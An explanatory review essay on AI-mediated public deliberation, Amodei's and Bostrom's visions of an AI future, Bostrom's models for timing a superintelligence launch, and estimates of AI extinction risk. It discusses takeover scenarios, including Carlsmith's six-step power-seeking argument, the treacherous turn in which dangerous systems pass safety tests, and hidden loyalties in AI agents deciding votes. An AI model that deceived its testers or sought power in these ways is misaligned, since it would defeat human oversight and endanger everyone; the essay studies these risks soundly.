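Public ownership would reduce companies' influence, but a ruling party could interfere with a public model. A simpler protection would be to publish the responses, with names removed, and let rival parties and journalists summarise them with different models. If the summaries differed, people would know to read the originals.

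### Who takes part?

Cheap software can let many more people join a discussion, but it doesn't make the participants representative of the public. The 18,000 Finns chose to take part, so their views may differ from those of people who had no time or interest. Taiwan dealt with part of this problem by texting people at random, but they still had to volunteer.

AI may also discourage some people from taking part in public discussions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described tasks such as fact-checking and summarising arguments to 1,850 people in Germany, and told them at random that either a person or an AI would do each one. Respondents were less willing to join a discussion when AI did the work, and expected the discussion to be worse. Those who saw AI as risky were especially reluctant. If they stayed away from a real consultation, its results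 would lean towards the views of people who like AI, which would be a particular problem if the consultation were about how to regulate AI.

The survey measured reactions to a description. People who actually used the Habermas Machine often liked it, but they had already agreed to take part, so their satisfaction doesn't show that reluctant citizens would change their minds.

### When the conflict is real

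Some political conflicts persist because people want incompatible things. A tenant who wants lower rent and a landlord who wants higher rent may understand each other perfectly. A statement they both endorse could leave open how much the rent should be.

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), one critic, Volpe, argues that designing a system to produce consensus may be based on a misreading of Habermas, who didn't say that people should organise a discussion around reaching agreement. Another, Palomo Hernández, argues that choosing what the software should maximise already means taking a view of what discussion is for. Both criticisms apply to the Habermas Machine, because its designers trained it to find statements that people would endorse.

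Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement as well as a shared opinion. It might record that everyone wants safer streets but disagrees about whether to have more police, which would give them a clearer question to vote on. This would be useful as long as officials didn't present the statement as public approval for their own plan.

The experiments also suggest that part of the new agreement came from people in the minority moving towards the majority's view. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. That may be reasonable if the majority had better arguments, but a count of changed minds can't show whether it did. The researchers found no sign that groups moved towards the majority because the machine's statements favoured it.

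### An AI representative for every citizen

AI mediators save more time for organisers than for the public. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, and proposes giving people AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. The physicist César Hidalgo had earlier imagined personal software agents that would learn their owners' views and vote on laws, replacing elected politicians.

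Flechtner tested groups of five AI agents on topics from twelve real citizens' assemblies, in 1,980 runs. The agents were about as respectful as people and gave reasons about as well, but their initial views were only about a third as diverse. The agents' views moved slightly apart as they talked, whereas people's views usually move closer together. The agents' reasoning index rose by only about 0.029 at best, less than a third of the human gain. It rose most on a practical question about a bridge and fell on some ethically contested questions, such as a policy on begging.

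In a smaller trial, he gave the agents personalities based on groups of real respondents. This made their opinions more diverse than those of people in real assemblies but didn't improve their reasoning. These agents didn't represent particular individuals, and one that knew its owner well might do better. But a citizen who sends even an accurate agent to an assembly may miss the chance to learn from other people and change her mind, and she could still be bound by the result. If one company ran millions of such agents, a hidden loyalty in them could decide votes without anyone persuading the voters.

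### Large claims from small trials

Supporters often describe these tools in sweeping terms. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, hopes for consultations that gather public opinion and act on it at a previously impossible scale. The introduction to The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* credits AI with "very promising results in Taiwan and elsewhere" in building consensus on polarising issues.

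The evidence that AI could make democracy work better is limited. The Habermas Machine was tested on groups of about five people who had no power to decide anything. Tessler and colleagues, who developed it, ask whether people would take part in good faith if real political interests were at stake, since participants could exaggerate their opinions to pull the group's statement towards their own views. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) calls the projects in this field "diverse, fragmented, and boutique".

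These tools also do less to address the third weakness, lack of information. The Habermas Machine can show officials what a group would accept, but *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it doesn't inform the participants. If they all believe something false, the machine may write a popular statement based on that mistake. An assembly can call experts to correct it. A chatbot might do the same job more cheaply, but its accuracy and neutrality would then matter even more.

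Better listening also can't make a government act. *Artificial Utopia* (Oswald, 2025) observes that most citizens' assemblies only advise. A council can ignore 18,000 people as easily as 40. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its near-total ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. The assembly had that effect without AI, but it depended on politicians who were willing to put the question to a vote.

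## What would an AI utopia be, and is it worth the risk?

AI's optimists hope for much more than better public consultations. Amodei thinks AI could defeat most diseases within a decade, and Bostrom has described a world in which machines can do everything people now have to do themselves. Both accept that trying to build such a world could destroy this one, and in 2026 Bostrom calculated how much of that risk might be worth taking.

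### A century of medicine in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asks what "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, could achieve in its first five to ten years. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks and to direct experiments in real laboratories. Its owners could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

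Amodei's answer depends on how much extra intelligence helps with a particular task. Just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, physicists short of data would gain little from being cleverer. Progress is also limited by how fast cells grow and by people's laws and habits. He therefore doubts that powerful AI would transform the world in days, but he also rejects the idea that these obstacles would stop it from achieving much.

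He expects intelligence to help a great deal in biology. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. Biologists could have made some of these discoveries much sooner. They had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, the next 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten. Amodei thinks that this could bring:

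- prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases
- a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease and cures for most mental illness
- a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years

Amodei admits that he had no rigorous method for making this list, and parts of it go beyond the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would reduce them by 87% over a century, not the 95% on his list. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died. Slowing ageing is a different problem, as he acknowledges, and it could take decades to find out whether a treatment works.

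He is less confident about poverty, because economic growth depends on institutions and honest officials as well as inventions. In his "dream scenario", poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year, twice the rate that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. Sub-Saharan Africa produces about $2,000 per person. At 20% a year, that would rise to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so the region would need most of the decade to reach China's present level.

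Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will inherently favour democracy, since better propaganda and surveillance would help dictators. He proposes that a coalition of democracies develop AI quickly, deny its rivals advanced chips and gain military superiority, while sharing the benefits with countries that join. Democracies could then give dissidents in other countries an AI that no dictator could block and that had the skills of an activist like Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. One danger is that a coalition powerful enough to make every rival give up might also be able to ignore its own citizens.

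Amodei's picture of this future has since changed less than his account of how to reach it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes his earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that has already dealt with the risks, then discusses those risks. According to Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, they include misaligned AI, misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei was still optimistic.

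In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he still wanted an alliance of democracies but now presented the state as both a protector and a possible instrument of AI tyranny. The larger change came that September, when he called for the industry to coordinate its pace. His 2024 plan had relied on democracies moving quickly. They can slow down and keep their lead only if their rivals also slow down or the lead is already long.

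### What would people do all day?

Amodei worries more about money than about whether people will find meaning. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people can enjoy swimming or video games without being the best in the world at them. But once AI can do all work better and more cheaply than people, he expects society to need a new way of sharing wealth, and he suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of it.

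Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) discusses the question of meaning in much more depth. It consists largely of lectures by a fictional Bostrom, whose students interrupt and argue. He supposes that people have built superintelligence safely and governed it well, so that nearly every practical problem has a solution.

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. It is the easier problem, since plenty of people already live well without a job. In deep redundancy, unpaid effort loses its practical point too. Someone who exercises to stay healthy could take a drug instead, and someone learning a language could have a machine put the knowledge straight into her brain. A robot might even be better than a parent at bringing up a child. People could still do these things, but they would have lost the usual reasons for doing them.

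People in this world could also alter their own minds, so anyone who found utopia boring could have the boredom removed. That might not solve the problem, because a man who has altered his brain to love counting blades of grass may still have a dull life, even though he will never be bored.

Bostrom offers five lines of defence against the charge that such lives would be empty:

1. They could be full of pleasure.
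2. Their experiences could be rich, for example through a deep appreciation of beauty or truth.
3. People could do some things purely for their own sake.
4. People could invent purposes, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole.
5. Other people and traditions could supply purposes that a machine can't fulfil.

The fifth defence is the strongest, because a machine's greater skill doesn't make it a substitute for a particular person. A girl who wants her father to watch her school play won't be satisfied with a more attentive robot. But this defence depends on people continuing to want things from each other, and some may come to prefer machines, as the old fear of alienation suggests.

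It may also be the best defence of democracy in such a world. If a superintelligence governed better than any parliament, voting, like exercise, would lose its practical purpose, but people would still have a reason to vote if they wanted to make decisions together and not just live with good ones. Häggström suspects that most readers will react to Bostrom's scenarios with something closer to "yuck".

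### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, while critics of the race to build it sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else now alive will probably die within decades, so he objects to treating a world without superintelligence as the safe choice.

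He takes a person-affecting view, which judges the choice only by what it does to people who already exist. His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one:

1. People have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30.
2. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people live for another 1,400 years on average.
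3. If the launch fails, it kills everyone at once. With a probability of failure *x*, launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years.
4. Launching therefore lengthens expected life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means that *x* must be below about 97%.

A more general formula allows for differences in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. The formula gives these limits on the acceptable risk:

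| Life after success | 1,400 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 97% | 33% |
| Twice as good | 99% | 67% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93% |

The limit falls to 33% if success adds only 20 years to the 40 that people already have. If people lived to 150, as Amodei hopes, a 30-year-old would have 120 years left, and the limit would be 67% if life were no better than now.

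### How long is it worth waiting?

A patient might postpone an operation if surgeons were getting better at it, but could die of the disease in the meantime. Bostrom builds this trade-off into a second model, in which research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year while people keep dying at the usual rate. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above this level:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

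The letter *r* stands for the speed of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. People should then launch as soon as the risk is below 18.6%, however high it was at the start. The best waiting times are:

| Risk now | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
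| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Launching immediately would give people an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting 9.4 years would raise this to about 910, even though about a fifth of the people alive at the start would die before the launch.

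Waiting gains little when safety research progresses very slowly, which favours an early launch, and soon becomes unnecessary when progress is fast. If safety research achieved nothing, launching immediately would be the best choice in the model even at a 95% risk, because a 5% chance of living another 1,400 years gives an expected 70 years, compared with the 40 people have otherwise.

In this model, changing the figure of 1,400 years to a million would raise the risk threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because people who expect either number of years lose most of what they hope for if they die before the launch. Some readers who commented on the paper online had thought that 1,400 was arbitrary and that a million would make rushing look better still. If success left people with only 60 years, however, they should wait until the risk fell to 6.4%, which would take almost 20 years from a starting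 point of 50%.

### Impatience and caution

In these figures, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Many people would value it less, so Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, which makes each year count for about 3% less than the one before. In the simple choice between now and never, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much.

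Discounting also lengthens the best wait, unless life after a successful launch is so good that impatient people want to start it sooner. These are the waits if the risk falls by 10% a year:

| Assumption | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after success | Launch now | 6.7 years |

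A better future justifies a shorter wait, but only up to a point. Even if life after success were infinitely better, people facing a 50% risk should still wait about three and a half years, because waiting improves their chance of reaching it.

Bostrom then allows for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, although the average result is the same as not playing. He uses a standard formula in which each extra year is worth slightly less than the one before, at a rate taken from research in health economics. At that rate, people would need about a 60% chance of winning to accept the bet. Allowing for risk aversion lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%, and lengthens the waits in his fuller models without changing the general pattern.

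### Fast to AGI, then a pause

The models so far assume that people could launch a superintelligence today and that safety research proceeds at a steady speed. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a more detailed version. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have AGI, he expects weeks or months of rapid safety progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, several years of moderate progress, and very slow progress after that.

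A pause is therefore most valuable just after AGI becomes possible and before anyone deploys it fully. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is also best to speed up the arrival of AGI, so that the period of rapid safety progress starts earlier. His slogan for the policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Developers could also test the system during the pause and launch only if the results were good enough. In Bostrom's version, the chance of failing a test equals the chance that the system would cause a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. He says such tests can identify terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

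Even these weak tests may be too optimistic. If Bostrom was right about the treacherous turn, the most dangerous systems might pass them most often. The burst of safety progress that he expects after AGI is also unproven, and the case for hurrying towards AGI depends heavily on it.

Some developments would make a longer wait worthwhile. If people became confident that medicine would cut deaths from ageing by 90% within five years, they could expect fewer deaths during a 50-year delay than occur in ten years at today's death rate. AI short of superintelligence might help develop such treatments, though Bostrom expects clinical trials to slow their arrival.

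Bostrom also lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. An exemption for national security could move AI into the military and make a coup easier. Strict enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He thinks the safest pause would be for the leading developer to use part of its lead for extra precautions, since the pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. But the leaders are only months apart, so such a pause would probably be short.

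He says none of this is a policy recommendation. He takes a person-affecting view and considers only "mundane" matters, leaving out questions such as whether digital minds deserve moral concern, whether aliens exist and whether people live in a computer simulation.

### Did Bostrom change his mind?

Bostrom had argued for over two decades that preventing extinction should be one of humanity's highest priorities. Häggström, whose views on AI were greatly influenced by Bostrom, found the new paper "a bit of a shock".

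The earlier argument took the impersonal view, which also counts people who may never be born. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the future could last billions of years.

In his waiting model, the best delay depends heavily on whose interests count. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, people alive today should wait 9.4 years. Someone who wanted to protect a billion-year future, and saw no other threat to it, should wait about 170 years. Until then, each year of delay would lose a billionth of that future but reduce the risk by more than that. If other disasters had a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, the best wait would fall to about 38 years, still four times as long as for people alive today.

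Bostrom has mostly changed the question he asks, not his beliefs. He had already raised the interests of existing people in 2002, and *Superintelligence* briefly discusses why concern for them favours speed. As Häggström acknowledges, Bostrom still accepts in the new paper that superintelligence could cause extinction. In replies to critics, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view was correct, only that it might form part of a better one.

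Still, Bostrom chose which question to publish on. Häggström says Bostrom can make a reckless policy look attractive and then, if challenged, insist that he was only exploring an assumption. Bostrom had planned to analyse the impersonal view in the same paper, but left it for later work he said might never get done. He also states some conclusions without their condition. For instance, he calls surgery the appropriate comparison for superintelligence without adding "for someone who cares only about people alive today". A reader who remembers only the surgery comparison and the slogan will take away advice that conflicts with most of Bostrom's earlier work.

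### The wish for humanity to continue

Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to Häggström's concern for future generations. Bostrom answered similar criticism by pointing out that governments don't give future people much weight either. They spend far more on today's citizens than on preventing climate change, and they leave large debts to their successors.

That is a fair description of public budgets, but a government can care less about future people and still mind whether there are any. One critic imagined that everyone in the world became infertile but lived happily until death. If only the welfare of existing people counted, there would be little wrong with this, yet almost any politician would call it a catastrophe.

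A person-affecting view could take this into account, because people alive now can want humanity to continue. Bostrom suggests that people's concern for each other roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents'. That reasoning applies to concern between the old and the young, but the wish for humanity to have descendants at all is a reason only for caution.

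Even a weak wish of this kind would make a large difference. In the example where a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their expected 910 years for later generations could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%.

The sources on both sides offer little evidence of how strong the wish is. Häggström expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and that they wouldn't accept even 1%. Others reply that falling birth rates and short-sighted politics suggest little concern for posterity. But people who choose not to have children may still want other people's children to live.

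### How good would success be?

The model has only two possible outcomes, extinction and a long, healthy life for everyone. Some online commenters thought it left out the worst possibility, in which a few people control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Good medicine would make such a tyranny worse by keeping its victims alive. If 1,400 years of life under it were as bad as the hoped-for 1,400 years would be good, each percentage point of tyranny risk should count twice as much as a percentage point of extinction risk.

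A related objection is that the simple test ignores who gets the extra years. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the share of people a launch is expected to kill. On that reading, a plan that killed 96% of humanity and gave the survivors 1,400 years each would pass the test, since the average would be 56 years instead of 40. Almost nobody would accept that plan, so average life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters. Bostrom does discuss giving extra weight to people who are worse off, but he leaves aside whether some countries and companies would gain more than others.

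Bostrom considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years, so living much longer would add little. If that were true, the best date to launch superintelligence would be much later, because the young would have more to lose and everyone would have less to gain. He rejects this view, arguing that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness, loneliness and loss, which he hopes superintelligence would reduce. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

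People may also be able to live longer without superintelligence. Critics suggested anti-ageing research, more intelligent human scientists and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on longevity or cryonics would make a longer delay reasonable for people alive today, but noted that very few people have chosen cryonics and that anti-ageing research has been slow. He had modelled a scenario in which death rates fall before superintelligence arrives but didn't estimate how likely it was, so his models can't show whether the alternatives deserve more effort than a race to AGI.

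### Who may accept the gamble for everyone?

A patient normally has to agree to an operation. If a company launched a superintelligence with a 20% chance of killing everyone, it would be imposing that risk on billions of people who had not agreed to it, including many who had refused.

Häggström considers this the most serious omission in Bostrom's paper. He argued in an earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), that developers need informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he proposes seeking it from a solid majority of the world's population. He also fears that Amodei, whose January essay ends with a call to prevail, might launch without asking for consent. Amodei had warned in *Machines of Loving Grace* that it is dangerous to view companies as "unilaterally shaping the world".

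Bostrom could reply to the comparison with surgery that people who are dying haven't consented to a delay either, and that a ban would take away what may be their only chance of a much longer life. But the two cases aren't equal, because doctors may not operate on an unwilling patient even to save someone else's life.

A worldwide vote would also have to settle conflicting interests. Bostrom observes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, so no single date would suit everyone. Suppose success would add just 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with nine years left could gain on average by accepting a risk of up to 69%, but someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 25%.

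Majority rule would let the winners of a vote risk the losers' lives, which constitutions often forbid. Children and future generations couldn't vote. Voters would also need a reasonable idea of the odds to give informed consent.

These problems make consent hard to obtain, but they don't entitle whoever builds the machine first to decide for everyone. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* asked for strong public support but didn't say how to measure it. A national election would be easier to organise than a world vote, but even if every American voted in favour, about 96% of the people whose lives were at stake would have no say.

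## How likely are these scenarios, and how can anyone tell?

Humanity has never gone extinct, so researchers can't estimate the odds of extinction by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires. They have instead used their own judgement, collected other people's, or split a scenario into steps and estimated the odds of each one. Their estimates range from far below 1% to more than 70%.

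### One person's judgement

In 2002, Bostrom gave 25% as the lowest reasonable figure for existential risk. This covered every cause, from nuclear war to engineered viruses, so we can infer little from it about the risk from AI alone. He also gave no end date, so the estimate could not be proved wrong however long humanity survived.

Bostrom described two ways to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe. The direct way is to estimate the probability of each possible disaster and add them up. The indirect way starts from general facts about the world, such as the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. This absence may mean that life rarely gets as far as it has on Earth, or that something usually destroys civilisations before they spread through space. Bostrom thought that evolutionary biology fits the first explanation, so he considered the absence only weak evidence of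 danger. He also warned against taking comfort from humanity's survival so far, because any species able to look back on its record must have survived.

These are reasons to take the danger seriously, but Bostrom didn't show how they lead to a probability of 25% rather than 5% or 60%. He thought the subject would deserve serious attention even if the probability were 1%.

Bostrom also suggested why people's intuitions might be wrong. Films and novels make some futures feel familiar, and people may mistake this familiarity for probability. For example, a war between human heroes and robots makes a better film than everyone suddenly dying. He called this error the good-story bias and recommended giving more credence to dull scenarios and less to dramatic ones. By that reasoning, people probably underrate gradual disempowerment, which has no villain or decisive battle. But the bias doesn't show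 how large the correction should be.

Many more people offered estimates in 2026. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The mathematician Klainerman (2026) mentions two higher estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The two may disagree less than they seem to, because only Williams's estimate assumes that nobody intervenes.

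International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. Both statements can be true, because people who give such estimates often use 10% to mean little more than "unlikely, but far too likely to ignore".

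### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results, collected in December 2024, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026). AI Impacts asked respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

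In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median has since doubled, but it can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents change their minds, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%. If two respondents in a hundred had answered a little lower, the median would have been below 10%. The mean rose by only two points and is probably the better guide to how much opinion shifted, though a minority with very high estimates pulls it up.

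The question combines two outcomes. Someone who expects machines to rule humanity forever but kill nobody could reasonably answer 90%. The survey therefore doesn't support the headlines, which often imply that researchers see a 10% chance of everyone dying. Like Bostrom, the survey sets no end date.

Wording matters even more when researchers are asked for dates. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about the automation of every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap is strange, and AI Impacts can't fully explain it. Since wording can change the answers this much, estimates of the probability of extinction probably can't be trusted to within a few percentage points.

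Earlier forecasts give another reason for caution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "moving horizon", in which forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The evidence for this is limited, and the AI Impacts surveys fit it only partly. In 2016 the forecast date for machines that could do every task was 45 years away, but by the end of 2024 it was only 18 years away. The dates also depend on analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents give only a few points on a curve, so analysts must draw the rest of each curve and decide how to combine them.

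### Who answers?

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. It had selected people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. This probably left out many staff at the companies building the most advanced AI, which now publish less. The missing researchers might know more about the danger, but they might also have more reason to play it down.

People who choose to attend an event about extinction can give much higher estimates than AI researchers do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event, asked before it began, gave a median estimate between 40% and 60%. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The Harvard question was also about "unimpeded" AI development, so the audience's choice to attend may not explain the whole gap.

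Some researchers decline to estimate the risk. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60% to 80%. Others thought it was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it. A median estimate leaves out this third group, although its answer may be the most defensible.

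Asking more people doesn't solve these problems. A larger sample reduces random error, but thousands of researchers can share the same blind spot, especially about politics and security, which lie outside their field.

### A tournament between experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tried to improve on surveys by having participants debate each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). It offered incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

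In their final forecasts, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. No one in 2022 could check forecasts about 2100, so prizes couldn't reward their accuracy, and each side had a plausible reason to discount the other. Superforecasters could suspect that people who study AI risk do so because they were already worried. The experts could reply that skill at predicting elections and oil prices doesn't qualify someone to predict a technology with no precedent.

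The institute's follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about one point of the 20-point gap. The groups were closer on the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how quickly the world can change.

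By 2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Achievement | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on the general-knowledge test MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
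| Score on the reading test QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to give less weight to their confidence that AI will develop too slowly to be dangerous, but it isn't evidence that their extinction estimate should be eight times higher, because an AI that can win a mathematics medal isn't necessarily a threat.

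Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about green technology. Neither beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. The institute also found almost no relationship between people's accuracy and their views on existential risk, so the tournament's best forecasters can't settle the argument. On a question that comes due in 2030, the experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave a 1% chance.

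People forecast better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close, although the one for a test of hacking ability was 20 percentage points too low. Nobody has a comparable record for events 75 years away.

### The odds if AI moves quickly

The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its survey of May and June 2026, it asked about the same kind of catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, but separated two possible futures. In one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates:

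| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Separate estimates for fast and slow futures are more useful than a single number because they show how much of the danger the experts attribute to speed. Someone who thought the two futures equally likely and ignored everything between them would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. People who expected a slow future could agree with every figure in the table and still worry much less.

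A median also doesn't show how widely experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Even professional forecasters can misread their own results. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an early report after critics noticed a mistake. It had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later describe AI progress, then presented the answers as the probability of that progress. But a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

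### Six steps to a takeover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a different method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the argument that AI will take over before 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that all six premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
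|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands strategy and has advanced abilities | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
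| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Because Carlsmith sets out separate premises, critics can say which one they reject instead of saying only that 5% is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, could accept the first two premises and reject the fifth, because they expect institutions to contain powerful AI.

The result still depends on six judgements, and small changes to them have a large effect. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points increases the result to 12%, while lowering them by the same amount reduces it to less than 2%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%. Reviewers who worked through the same premises reached estimates from far below 1% to more than 70%.

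A long chain of premises can easily make a danger look too small. People rarely feel confident enough to give a premise 99%, so they say 90%. Over ten premises, that lowers the combined probability from about 90% to about 35%. They may also forget to judge each premise as if the earlier ones were true. A 40% chance of permanently losing control may seem high today, but it would seem too low in a world where power-seeking machines had already done a trillion dollars of damage.

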